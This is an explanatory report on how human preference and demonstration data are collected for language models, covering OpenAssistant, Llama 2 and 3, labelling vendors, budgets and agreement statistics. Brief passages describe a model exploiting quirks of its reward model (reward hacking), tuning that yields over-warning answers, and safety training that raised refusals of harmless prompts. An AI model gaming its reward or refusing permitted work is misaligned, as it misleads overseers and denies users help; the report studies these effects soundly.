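OpenAssistant set out to create a public alternative to companies' private data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 small tasks. A volunteer could write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant, reply as the user, label a message or rank several replies. Because conversations were split up in this way, little work was lost when a volunteer left. Volunteers earned points, with more for assistant replies because they took the most effort. Part of the reward depended on how others rated the message. Moderators had a separate table, the "Trollboard", which listed the people who had received the most complaints.

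The project produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, about 95% of them from people, along with 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers started 66,497 conversation trees, in which each message can have several alternative replies, and completed 10,968. Another 52,159 contained only an opening prompt. Even with thousands of volunteers, the project evidently didn't get the different kinds of work in the proportions it needed. Writing prompts was so popular that the site held a lottery to decide which ones would receive replies.

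In all these projects, a few people did much of the work. About 20 workers produced 80% of Anthropic's data. If that share held throughout, they averaged around 6,500 comparisons each. For *WebGPT*, OpenAI hired 10 contractors through Upwork and 46 through the vendor Surge AI, and five of the 56 supplied about half of the data. A small group of heavy users also wrote a significant part of OpenAssistant's data. A large headcount therefore doesn't guarantee a wide range of opinions, and a project that loses a handful of people may lose much of its output.

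### Llama 2

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger commercial operation. Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public collections of instructions. Millions more examples were available from third parties, but the researchers found many of them too uniform and too poor in quality, particularly for conversation. They set these aside and collected several thousand better examples through vendors, after which results "notably improved". They stopped collecting at 27,540 demonstrations. The paper gives no figures for the improvement, so it is evidence that the better examples helped, but not of how much.

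Meta selected labellers with four tests, more demanding than OpenAI's. The first, on grammar, reading and writing, took 50 minutes, and candidates needed 90% on its opening part to continue. The second had 42 questions, mostly on sensitive topics and ranking answers, and required 80% agreement with Meta's criteria. In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers and had to match the Meta team on more than 26 of 31 questions. For the last, they wrote answers to at least six prompts, and the researchers marked the answers by hand. As at OpenAI, the tests measured language skills and agreement with the company's guidelines, not specialist knowledge.

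Experienced content managers reviewed the screened labellers' work and approved it, made small repairs, or rejected it with feedback. Even so, Touvron and colleagues found that data from different vendors and platforms could produce models with markedly different performance. They name no vendors and don't report how large the differences were, but the finding suggests that a buyer cannot judge data by the number of examples or by the vendor's assurances.

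To check quality, Meta's researchers compared 180 handwritten answers with answers from the model they had just fine-tuned. To their surprise, the model's were often as good. More handwritten demonstrations of the same kind would then teach the model little, so Meta shifted its effort to collecting comparisons between answers. The year before, crowdworkers had preferred the answers of Anthropic's model to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues cautioned that this might not hold for real tasks.

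Both checks were limited. Meta's was small and relied on its own researchers' judgment, and Anthropic's used crowdworkers as judges, like the people whose choices had trained the model. Neither result shows that a model could match a specialist on a hard question, because neither company had set out to hire specialists.

For each comparison, a Meta labeller wrote a prompt and chose between two answers from different versions of the model. Meta preferred pairs to OpenAI's longer rankings because pairs let it collect more varied prompts. Labellers judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks with separate guidelines, and Meta trained a reward model for each.

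Meta's 1,418,091 comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561, the seventh 84,388 and the last 249,356, and the final three contained 45% of the total. Meta was adding labellers throughout, and existing ones became faster with practice. The work also became harder, as Meta asked for simple prompts at first and more complex ones later. The average length of an example, including the earlier conversation, rose from 547 to 1,008 tokens.

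Meta's reward models were still improving as it added data, with no sign of levelling off, and Touvron and colleagues concluded that more comparisons would help further. This is fairly direct evidence that Meta could have used more human data than the million-plus comparisons it had. The researchers don't explain whether money, time or a shortage of suitable labellers set the limit.

### Why comparisons go out of date

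A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that labellers have compared. If the first comparisons on the ibuprofen question are between flat yeses and vague warnings, the reward model learns to score warnings higher, and the language model soon always gives one. A good answer now differs from a mediocre one in whether it explains the risk to the kidneys or suggests a suitable painkiller, but the reward model was trained on few comparisons of that kind. If it keeps raising the score for each additional warning, reinforcement learning will produce answers full of warnings.

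Bai and colleagues tested for this kind of exploitation. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to score highly with the first reward model, and used the second only to score the same answers. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first reward model gave higher scores than the second. By then, the language model was partly learning to exploit quirks of the first reward model, and its answers were improving less than that reward model's scores suggested.

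To fix this, they gave workers the latest model, collected new comparisons, trained a new reward model and repeated the cycle roughly every week for about five weeks. The resulting model clearly beat the one trained on older data, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. So they ran a controlled test with two training runs of equal size, one using 44,000 comparisons of answers from the first model and the other using about 15,000 from each of the three sources in the table above. Workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixed data.

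Extra data can't explain that result, but the test doesn't separate the effect of fresher data from that of more varied data, because the mixed data came from several kinds of model and the other data from only one. Bai and colleagues also mention that their workforce changed during the project and had probably improved by the time the later comparisons were collected. The result is still good evidence for collecting data in stages, whichever of these factors contributed most.

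Touvron and colleagues at Meta warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the language model changes, so they also collected comparisons from the latest versions before each new round of tuning.

As Meta's model improved, labellers in later batches rated far more pairs as nearly equal and far fewer as clearly different. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller picks the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time when the two scores differ by 2, but only 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences, and Meta later did the same for Llama 3. A project that does this must pay for more comparisons to get the same number of usable ones.

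Quality checks can also become less reliable as the model changes. In the project described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI mixed gold items into the real tasks to monitor freelancers. At first, freelancers couldn't tell them apart because the same model had written the answers in both. As training changed the model, the real tasks began to look different from the gold items. Labellers who gave absolute scores also adjusted their standards to the answers they were seeing, so the same score could mean different things early and late in the project.

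Old comparisons can still be useful. Meta had access to about 1.5 million public comparisons, none of which involved its own model's answers. About three-quarters compared posts people had written on forums such as Stack Exchange, and most of the rest, including Anthropic's, compared other models' answers. Meta kept some in the training mix for its reward models because it saw no harm from them and thought they might make the reward models harder to exploit. In a 2024 post on the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert recalls an unsuccessful attempt at the AI company Hugging Face to improve one model with comparisons collected for another, though it involved only a small contract.

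Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on comparisons from every round. For direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model itself, Meta mainly used the latest batches, because the answers in them were closest to what the current model would write.

Lambert points out that working in rounds also fits vendors' delivery schedules, and that a developer would rather discover a problem in a small training run than after the whole order has arrived.

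### Llama 3

Meta collected labels for Llama 3 in six rounds, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. In each round, labellers compared answers from two models that might have different strengths. For example, one might be better at code. Meta studied the results, gave labellers specific feedback and asked for harder prompts in areas where the model lagged.

The main change to the labellers' task was that, after choosing an answer, they could edit it. Prompts with an edited answer had the ranking edited > chosen > rejected, which gave three pairs instead of one. Instead of rewriting the answer, a labeller could tell the model what was wrong and have it try again, so a person did not always write the "edited" answer. Editing can also correct a flaw that both answers share. If both answers to the ibuprofen question fail to mention the kidneys, choosing between them can't teach the reward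 model that the omission matters, but an edit that adds the missing sentence can.

Models wrote most of the answers Meta used for supervised fine-tuning. Meta took a prompt from its labelling work and had the best recent model write 10 to 30 answers. The reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring answer became a training example, a procedure called rejection sampling. Suppose the model writes 20 answers about ibuprofen and two of them explain the risk to the kidneys. If training on labellers' earlier choices has led the reward model to give higher scores to answers with that explanation, one of the two will probably be selected, and the model will be trained on a good answer that no labeller wrote.

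This procedure extends labellers' judgements to answers they never saw, since a reward model can score any number of them. It also spreads their mistakes. If labellers tend to choose confident answers over correct ones, rejection sampling will fill the next set of training examples with confident answers. The method is also limited on the hardest prompts, because it can't pick a good answer if the model never writes one.

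Meta acknowledges that "most of our training data is model-generated", but the role of people varied from one skill to another:

- For code, Meta generated over 2.7 million synthetic examples. It considered this cheaper than intensive human labelling and easier to scale, and the labellers' own expertise no longer set the limit.
- In languages other than English, linguists and native speakers produced 2.4% of the examples for supervised fine-tuning. The remainder came from existing language datasets, rejection sampling and translated reasoning problems.
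- For very long documents, Meta relied mainly on synthetic data because it found it impractical to have people read so much text.
- For tools such as search engines, Meta relied on people's judgements and edits. Labellers judged each step separately, including the search request and the use made of the results, and edited a step when both options had serious problems. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples so that they would have less to correct.

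General English accounted for 82% of Llama 3's comparisons, code for 7%, reasoning and tools for 6%, and other languages for 5%. Meta published these shares without the total, so outsiders cannot tell whether Llama 3 needed more comparisons than Llama 2.

Thomas Scialom, who led this work on Llama 3, told the podcast *Latent Space* that "100%" of a budget for such data should be spent on preferences. Lambert, who quotes the remark, concluded that preferences were the only human data left in the new recipe, which other developers, including Apple and NVIDIA (for Nemotron-4), had broadly adopted. That is a slight overstatement for Llama 3, because people also wrote prompts, edited answers and supplied examples in several languages. But they had largely stopped writing ordinary answers from scratch, which had been a large part of the work on InstructGPT two years earlier.

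### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

Recent disclosures give far less detail. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in the European Union in July, covers this kind of data in one phrase, listing "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the contents of a text collection of more than 10 trillion tokens. Anthropic also reports obtaining private datasets from third parties, but describes the datasets only as covering "diverse domains and content types".

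The summary does not give the number of labellers or comparisons, or describe the labellers' instructions, tests or pay. It also does not specify whether people or models produced the preferences. Anthropic does disclose that it may train on two sources of human feedback that need no vendor: conversations from users who send feedback or agree to share their data, and data from its employees' use of unreleased models.

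Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes alongside major models, briefly cover labellers' working conditions. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a machine-written digest of the card for Claude Opus 4.8, reports that people label data for Anthropic through outside platforms, which have agreed to Anthropic's wellness standards for crowdworkers. According to the digest, the card doesn't specify those standards or how Anthropic enforces them.

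Anthropic discloses much more about the people who test its models for dangerous abilities. Its 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a plant biology exercise in which six biologists with doctorates each worked with a language model specialist for 16 hours. The card reports who the participants were, what they had to produce and how independent experts graded it. A similar paragraph about the people who provided the preference data would fill most of the gaps in the Opus 5 summary.

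*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an assessment of what developers disclose, reports that every company in the index's first edition, in 2023, was already opaque about data labour. In the 2024 edition, several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data. That statement could be accurate but misleading, because a developer can train on the output of another company's model, and that company may have employed thousands of labellers.

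The record is also uneven because developers choose what to publish. Meta was giving Llama 2 away, and Touvron and colleagues wanted other researchers to be able to build on it, so they had a reason to explain their methods. A company that sells access to its models has less reason to tell competitors where it finds labellers or what it asks of them. The shift from written answers to comparisons and model-written answers is well documented at Meta, and Lambert found similar methods in other companies' reports, but this evidence covers only companies that chose to publish.

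Even the detailed accounts mostly describe methods that worked. They contain little about rejected deliveries, abandoned projects or experts the developer couldn't hire, which would be the best evidence of a shortage. Costs are usually missing too. Lambert could only estimate, partly from rumours, that Meta had spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data. The short disclosures of 2026 are even harder to interpret. Companies might write less about labellers because they depend on them less, or because they now consider their labelling methods a trade secret.

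## How a large labelling project is run

Suppose a developer finds that its model gives poor advice about combining medicines, such as ibuprofen with lisinopril, and orders 10,000 demonstrations from a vendor, to be delivered within six weeks. Lambert gives six weeks as the length of a typical contract for comparisons. Three accounts of real projects cover most of the steps from such an order to its delivery.

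*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, reports the experiences of more than 30 workers, many of whom found work through the vendor Mercor. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at the vendor Centific in which labellers marked names, passport numbers and other personal data in texts from 13 combinations of language and country. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes how six Polish institutions built a dataset for a family of models that the Polish government funded.

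Most of the workers Dzieza spoke to asked for pseudonyms, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. The other two accounts come from teams that were describing their own work and had reason to emphasise what went well.

Job titles vary, but the work on a large order usually divides roughly like this:

| Role | Work |
|---|---|
| Developer | Finds the weakness in the model, specifies the data, tests each delivery |
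| Vendor's project managers | Recruit labellers, set pay and target times, maintain the guidelines, deliver batches |
| Team leads | Release tasks, answer questions, pass on changes |
| Labellers | Write prompts, answers and rubrics |
| Reviewers | Correct, return or reject drafts, settle disagreements |

Labellers often specialise further. Dzieza met people who wrote rubrics, people who graded those rubrics, and people who used them to grade a model's answers. Others wrote the ideal answer, or "golden output". Some wrote a "reasoning trace", which explains each step towards the ideal answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

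Labellers rarely know which developer they are working for. Managers refer to "the client" and give the project a codename, and a labeller who discovers the client's identity isn't allowed to tell even colleagues. So if a pharmacist working as a labeller is unsure how cautious the developer wants an answer to be, they can't ask the developer directly. The question has to go through a team lead and the vendor, and it might not reach the developer.

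### Deciding what to order

The specification sets out which subjects the prompts should cover, how many prompts of each kind are needed, and what makes an answer good. For the medicines order, it might divide the prompts among painkillers, antibiotics and heart drugs, and define when the model should advise someone to see a doctor.

The PLLuM team began with a short, improvised list of task types, mostly factual questions and brief pieces of writing, and extended it as they went. The sample they later released has 1,278 items covering 12 types, 126 subtypes and 34 topics. In the full set of human-written items, 43% test knowledge, 25% ask for a piece of writing and 6% involve programming.

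The team also tried adapting examples from public datasets. This worked at first, but many of the examples were simplistic or wrong and needed correction. Once the team had enough data to fine-tune early versions of the models, labellers talked with them and corrected their replies. This added more than 3,500 dialogues, averaging about 12 turns. By the end, people had written or adapted 47,295 items, of which 38,106 went into training. Another 33,789 came from converting existing language datasets with templates, and models wrote 5,679.

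Fixing a narrow weakness may take very little data. In a Polish email, the line after "Szanowny Panie," ("Dear Sir,") should begin with a lowercase letter, and no comma follows the closing phrase. Early PLLuM models mixed these rules with English ones. Pęzik and colleagues found that fewer than 100 well-written examples were enough to teach the Polish conventions.

Other weaknesses can't be fixed with demonstrations alone. On a 600-question test of Polish language and culture, Meta's own fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B scored 47.8%. The base model scored 38.7% after fine-tuning on the PLLuM data, and 65.2% when the team continued pre-training it on Polish text before fine-tuning. Before paying for 10,000 demonstrations, the developer should therefore check that the medicines model already has the facts they contain, and train it on a small batch.

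### Recruitment, interviews and tests

One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, answered a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting work at $45 an hour or more. The advertisement led to Mercor, where an AI named Melvin interviewed her on camera and asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a job. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. In an account excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler also describes being interviewed by AI and then working under managers who had recently graduated.

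Mercor's workers create a profile and browse the available positions, according to Contrary Research, which writes about companies for investors. Vendors also approach people directly. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) quotes an email that invited Horgan, a science writer, to join Mercor's network of "generalists", who write prompts and reference answers and grade models' output. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes the skills that companies want as essentially editorial, such as judging whether a text is clear and accurate.

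AI interviews cost vendors little, and labellers are officially independent contractors who are owed nothing while they wait for work. Vendors therefore recruit more people than they need. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three, which Dzieza says is not unusual. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists the people doing the better-paid work in October as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Vendors can recruit from all of these groups for general writing, but the medicines order needs pharmacists, doctors or nurses.

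Many projects add a test of the task itself to the interview. An interview about a résumé can show that a pharmacist knows the subject, but it reveals less about whether they can write a clear answer while following 30 pages of instructions. Centific admitted only candidates who scored at least 85% on a qualification test. Many of its labellers already had experience in linguistics or language models but still needed training in the subject matter of the texts.

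Meena and colleagues don't mention whether Centific paid people to take the test. If a quarter of candidates pass a one-hour test, finding 240 labellers takes 960 hours of testing. Paying candidates $60 an hour would cost about $58,000, a modest sum for a vendor. If the vendor doesn't pay, each candidate gives up an hour's pay, which matters more to them, and the three-quarters who fail get nothing in return.

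### Trial runs and guidelines

No set of guidelines anticipates every case, so a careful project starts small. Centific worked in three phases, and the volumes for Polish were typical of the larger languages:

| Phase | Tasks in Polish | Expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 80–85 | Every task |
| Training | 1,000–1,200 | 50–80% of disagreements, depending on the language |
| Production | 4,000–4,200 | 10–15% of the data |

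Some categories were unclear in the pilot. Labellers confused bank card numbers with bank account numbers, and social security numbers with health numbers, which some countries use interchangeably. The vendor rewrote the guidelines and added examples of right and wrong labels. It then analysed disagreements every week, revised the guidelines again, retrained labellers on common errors and held live question sessions.

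Meena and colleagues report that accuracy improved between pilot and production in 10 of the 13 groups. For Brazilian Portuguese, recall, the share of the personal data that labellers identified correctly, rose from 11% to 96%. Labellers got credit for a text only if they found every item in it, in the right order. But the pilot contained only 50 to 55 texts in that language, and in production the experts checked only a sample. They also built the correct answer from the better of two labellers' submissions, which probably made the labellers look more accurate than they were. A rise this large is still hard to explain without a real improvement. Labellers can't apply unwritten rules, so much of the rise probably came from clearer instructions.

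A pilot for the medicines order would raise similar questions, such as whether an answer should give a dose, or recommend paracetamol to someone who may drink heavily. If the guidelines don't settle these questions, labellers will make different choices, and the model will learn from contradictory answers.

Some workers at Mercor had much less help. When one asked for guidance, a manager replied "Use your judgment" with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta to tag Instagram videos and invited the project's roughly 5,000 workers to do the same job under a new name. Dzieza reports that the new project's chat had no team leads or help channels. Workers filled the remaining channels with questions, including whether they had to repeat assessments they had already passed. Cutting supervision saves the vendor money but removes its main way of finding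 out that an instruction makes no sense.

### Writing and review

In production, team leads release tasks and labellers complete them, often with a target time. On Katya's first project, labellers spent several hours on each task, writing a prompt, the ideal answer and a rubric. Other people then reviewed the work.

Centific gave each production task to at least two labellers. The platform accepted the task if their agreement reached a threshold, which was set between 85% and 100% depending on the language. Otherwise, an expert reviewer chose the better submission, corrected it if necessary and recorded the type of error: a missing label, a wrong label or a label covering the wrong words. Managers used each labeller's quality score, based on these records, to decide whether to retrain them, remove them or give them more work. Quality managers then monitored the results as a second layer of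 review.

Labels that mark personal data can be accepted automatically when two people agree, because careful labellers should mark the same words. Demonstrations need a human reviewer, since two good answers to the same question about ibuprofen may have hardly a sentence in common. The reviewer has to read every draft, check the facts and compare it with the guidelines. A senior reviewer can then check a sample of the accepted drafts, mainly to see whether the first reviewers are too strict or too lenient.

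Reviewing only a sample from the start would be much cheaper, but it would let many bad drafts through. If 30% of drafts are bad and reviewers read 15% of a delivery of 10,000, about 2,550 of the 8,500 unread drafts will be bad.

Reviewers can fix some faulty drafts instead of discarding them. The PLLuM team used human comparisons of model answers as well as demonstrations, with more than 50 labellers working on over 40,000 items. When none of the models' answers met the team's criteria, the labeller wrote a new one. A reviewer on the medicines order could similarly edit a mostly sound draft.

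### An illustrative budget

The budget for the medicines order depends on how long people take and how much of their work survives review. Assume that a draft takes 1.5 hours to write and 0.5 hours to review, and that 70% of drafts are eventually accepted. The hours needed for each accepted demonstration are then

(writing hours + review hours) / acceptance rate = (1.5 + 0.5) / 0.7 ≈ 2.86

because the project also spends two hours on every draft that it rejects. Getting 10,000 accepted demonstrations takes 14,286 drafts and about 28,600 hours. At $60 an hour for everyone, that is $1.7 million in pay, or some 240 people working 20 hours a week for six weeks.

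| Acceptance rate | Drafts | Hours | Pay | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11,111 | 22,200 | $1.3 million | 185 |
| 70% | 14,286 | 28,600 | $1.7 million | 238 |
| 50% | 20,000 | 40,000 | $2.4 million | 333 |

If the acceptance rate falls from 70% to 50%, the same number of demonstrations costs 40% more, an increase of nearly $700,000. The acceptance rate depends on both the vendor's decisions and the developer's. If the vendor's reviewers pass 78% of drafts and the developer accepts 90% of those, the overall rate is about 70%.

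Repairing faulty drafts saves a lot of time and money. If reviewers can fix half of them in another half-hour each, the order takes about 24,400 hours and costs $1.5 million.

The $60 rate is plausible, but rates vary widely. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, summarising a Bloomberg report, gives Mercor's contract rates as $20 to $185 an hour. At those rates, 28,600 hours would cost between $0.6 million and $5.3 million. The developer would also have to pay for the vendor's managers, software and margin.

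Finishing in six weeks may be harder than keeping to the price. If the pilot and training take two weeks, the project needs about 360 people for the remaining four. Expecting twenty hours a week from each person may also be optimistic. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Slashdot's summary says it pays them over $1.5 million a day. That is about $350 per person per week, or less than six hours of work at $60 an hour. The figures come from different months and cover many kinds of work, so this is only a rough check. But the clinicians who wrote the rubrics described earlier averaged about two hours a week, and at that pace the medicines order would need almost 2,400 qualified people.

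### Items that have to defeat the current model

Developers increasingly want only tasks that their models can't yet do, although the budget was calculated as if any good demonstration were worth buying. Mercor's workers call prompts for such tasks "stumpers". One of Katya's later projects closely resembled her first, except that, before writing the rubrics, she had to find prompts that made the model fail.

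Developers ask for this because supervised fine-tuning on an ideal answer changes little if the model already gives that answer a high probability. Reinforcement learning depends on differences between scores. If the model writes 20 answers about ibuprofen and all of them earn full marks on the rubric, or all score zero, there is no basis for favouring one over another. The most useful prompts for this kind of training are therefore ones that the model sometimes gets right.

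Finding such prompts is slow because models fail in unexpected places. Dzieza gives the example of a model that can solve advanced physics problems but tells a traveller to change between train lines that don't connect. Labellers have to try many prompts, and the number grows as the model improves. If a share f of a labeller's prompts defeat the model, it takes 1/f attempts on average to find one. With t hours per attempt, the formula becomes

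hours per accepted item = (t/f + writing hours + review hours) / acceptance rate

Assume that each attempt takes 15 minutes, including checking the model's answer, and keep the other numbers in the medicines budget the same.

| Share of prompts that defeat the model | Hours to find one | Hours per accepted item | Pay for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such requirement | 0 | 2.9 | $1.7 million |
| 50% | 0.5 | 3.6 | $2.1 million |
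| 25% | 1 | 4.3 | $2.6 million |
| 10% | 2.5 | 6.4 | $3.9 million |
| 5% | 5 | 10.0 | $6.0 million |

As the model's failure rate falls, the cost rises slowly at first and then steeply. It rises by a fifth when the failure rate falls from 50% to 25%, but by more than half when the rate falls from 10% to 5%, even though the answers don't get longer and the labellers' hourly pay doesn't rise.

The clearest real example is a worker with a master's degree in linguistics, who had written rubrics steadily for a year. In late 2025, the model began to find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. If his weekly hours stayed the same, each rubric took at least three times as long. His colleagues had the same difficulty, and the project soon ended. Dzieza concludes that the model had extracted what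 they knew. The developer may also have decided that each rubric now cost too much. Either way, linguists were not in short supply (this one had been out of work for five months), but questions that a linguist could answer and the model couldn't had become scarce.

Review also becomes more important as models improve, because labellers' mistakes can look like model failures and make up a growing share of the apparent failures. Suppose labellers' reference answers are wrong on 4% of prompts. If the model is wrong on 40%, then 1,000 prompts produce 400 real failures and about 24 false ones, in which the model was right and the labeller was wrong. The false failures are about 6% of the total. If the model improves until it is wrong on only 4% of prompts, and the labellers' error rate stays the same, there are 40 real failures and about 38 false ones. Nearly half of the apparent failures would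 then teach the model something false unless reviewers caught them.

Some projects look for failures in longer pieces of work. In what Mercor calls world-building, a team of lawyers, bankers or consultants role-plays a real team in its profession, with its own email accounts, calendars and chat. In one example, the team works for a fictional mining company that is deciding whether to enter the data-centre business. The team produces a hundred or more documents, and one worker described spending several 16-hour days on this. A second team then writes tasks that a model fails when it works with the documents, along with rubrics and ideal answers. If five people each spend three 16-hour days on the documents, the project has used 240 hours before anyone writes a task. Spread over 50 tasks, that adds almost five hours to each.

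### Acceptance, payment and the next batch

When a batch arrives, the developer can have its own specialists read a sample. If they read 200 of the medicines demonstrations and find serious faults in 20, the true rate of serious faults in the whole batch is probably between about 6% and 14%. That is precise enough to reject a very bad batch, but not to tell a fairly good one from a slightly better one.

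The more important test is whether the data improves the model. People across the industry described the same cycle to Dzieza. A developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry, so a vendor recruits chemists. They work until they have produced a batch, then stop while the developer trains on the data and examines the results. The developer may then order more or request something slightly different. It may also switch vendors or end the project, even if the batch fully met the specification.

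The labellers usually have no work on the project during these pauses. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can be extended, paused or ended at any time as clients' needs change. A senior employee at another large data company said developers often give vendors little notice either, sometimes because they don't yet know what data they need.

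Changes to the order also affect pay. Vendors estimate their costs in advance, and if new instructions make tasks slower, the estimate is too low. In the medicines budget, pay comes to about $171 per accepted demonstration. If the developer adds a requirement to defeat the model, and each draft then takes an hour longer, the cost rises to $257. To stay within the original figure, the vendor would have to cut pay from $60 to $40 an hour, or get three hours' work done in two.

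Mercor's workers described both responses. Katya's stumper project paid $8 an hour less than her first one and allowed the same time for a harder task. Nearly all the workers Dzieza spoke to said demands had risen while pay and time limits had fallen. Pay on the Instagram project fell from $21 to $16 an hour for identical work, and thousands of people still joined, which suggests Mercor had no shortage of people for general tasks.

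Mercor pays for time recorded by a program called Insightful, which tracks activity on the worker's computer and can mark minutes as unproductive. A worker named Chris saw colleagues disappear from the project after they admitted exceeding the target time. He began reading instructions with the program switched off, and when a task ran over, he finished it unpaid. A retail expert, whose job was to write requests for inventory dashboards that a model would fail to fulfil, saw the target fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She also switched the program off, and turned to chatbots for help. On such a project, the recorded time per task would fall even though it was probably taking longer to write requests that the model failed. A developer or vendor that used those records to plan the next order would set the budget too low.

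The developer can use its own test results to improve the next specification. PLLuM's comparisons concentrated on safety. After training on them, the 70B model's rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts fell from 70.7% to 0.8%, but its rate of refusing harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 5.2%. A sensible next order would include more harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training on the comparisons also brought back some of the English punctuation that the email examples had removed, because models trained mostly on English had written many of the answers. Labellers who compare answers therefore need the same style rules as those who write them.

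For the medicines order, tests might show that the model answers questions about painkillers well but still gives poor advice to people with kidney disease. The next batch would then cover only kidney disease, and its questions would have to be ones the model still answered badly after training on the first 10,000 demonstrations. The vendor would keep the few pharmacists who specialise in kidney patients and start looking for more.

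## Measurements of label quality

A developer pays labellers to compare answers because it doesn't already know which ones are better, so it has no answer key for checking their choices. Most projects therefore begin with the agreement rate, which they can measure without knowing the right answer.

### Agreement and chance

The raw agreement rate is the number of matching judgements divided by the number of items that both labellers judged. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for such a complex task. Researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed 73% of the time.

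Some of this agreement is luck, because two people who tossed coins to choose between two answers would match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when labellers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. If each InstructGPT judgement had been a choice between two answers with even odds, p_e would be 0.5, and the observed agreement of 72.6% would give a kappa of 0.226 / 0.5, or about 0.45. That is a little under half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This calculation is a simplification, since the labellers ranked several answers at a time.

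Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two labellers mark answers as safe or unsafe, and each calls 90% of them safe. If they chose at random at that rate, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the answers. An agreement rate of 90% would then give a kappa of only 0.44, about the same as for InstructGPT.

Kappa has several variants. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a rating scale, and Krippendorff's alpha can handle more than two labellers and missing labels. Like kappa, both are 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Researchers often call values above 0.6 "substantial", but that threshold is only a convention.

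### From agreement to accuracy

Developers care about agreement mainly as a clue to accuracy, and getting from one to the other takes an assumption. Suppose every pair has one better answer, each labeller picks it with the same probability q, and labellers make their mistakes independently. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p_o = q² + (1 − q)²

If two labellers agree on 72.6% of pairs (p_o = 0.726) and make errors independently at the same rate, each is right with probability q of about 0.84. The majority of three such labellers is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 0.93. Buying three labels per pair instead of one would cut the error rate from about 16% to 7%.

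The Reddit summaries provide a rough check. If the labellers' mistakes were independent, their 70% agreement rate would imply an accuracy of 82%, close to the 81% they scored on the ten gold items.

The inference fails when labellers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a fifth of the pairs are misleading, like the one with a confident yes about ibuprofen and a vague warning, and each labeller picks the better answer on only 20% of these. If labellers are right about 84% of the time on the other pairs, they still agree 72.6% of the time overall, because they often choose the same wrong answer on the misleading pairs.

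| Labels per pair, decided by majority | Correct if mistakes are independent | Correct if a fifth of pairs mislead most labellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 72% |
| 3 | 93% | 77% |
| 9 | 99% | 80% |

The agreement rate is the same in both scenarios, so a developer can't use it to tell which one a project is in. In the second scenario, accuracy never rises above 80%, however many labels the developer buys. On the misleading pairs, extra labels reduce accuracy, from 20% with one labeller to 2% with a majority vote of nine.

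Collecting more labels for each item reduces the noise from misreadings and careless clicks. It doesn't remove a shared bias, such as a preference for confident answers, because each new labeller from the same pool probably has it too. It also doesn't make up for a lack of expertise. Labellers who don't know how ibuprofen affects the kidneys may all rely on the same misleading cue, such as tone. If they instead guess at random between two answers, a majority vote is right half the time, the same as a single label.

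Labellers can agree often without having been carefully selected. InstructGPT's second group of labellers hadn't taken OpenAI's screening test, but they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the labellers who had passed it.

### Pairs with no clear winner

The calculations so far assume that every pair has a better answer, but some pairs don't. One person with a sore knee may want a one-sentence answer and another may want an explanation, so two careful labellers can disagree without either being wrong.

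In the Llama 2 results, the signal weakens quickly as answers become more alike. Touvron and colleagues tested Meta's reward models on pairs kept out of training and grouped the results by how strongly the labeller preferred the chosen answer.

| Labeller's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model, on helpfulness pairs | Safety model, on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
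| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Touvron and colleagues found that their reward models did little better than chance on pairs of answers that labellers rated as nearly equal. They attribute this to labellers' subjectivity and to the fine details that separate similar answers, and report that people also agreed less on such pairs.

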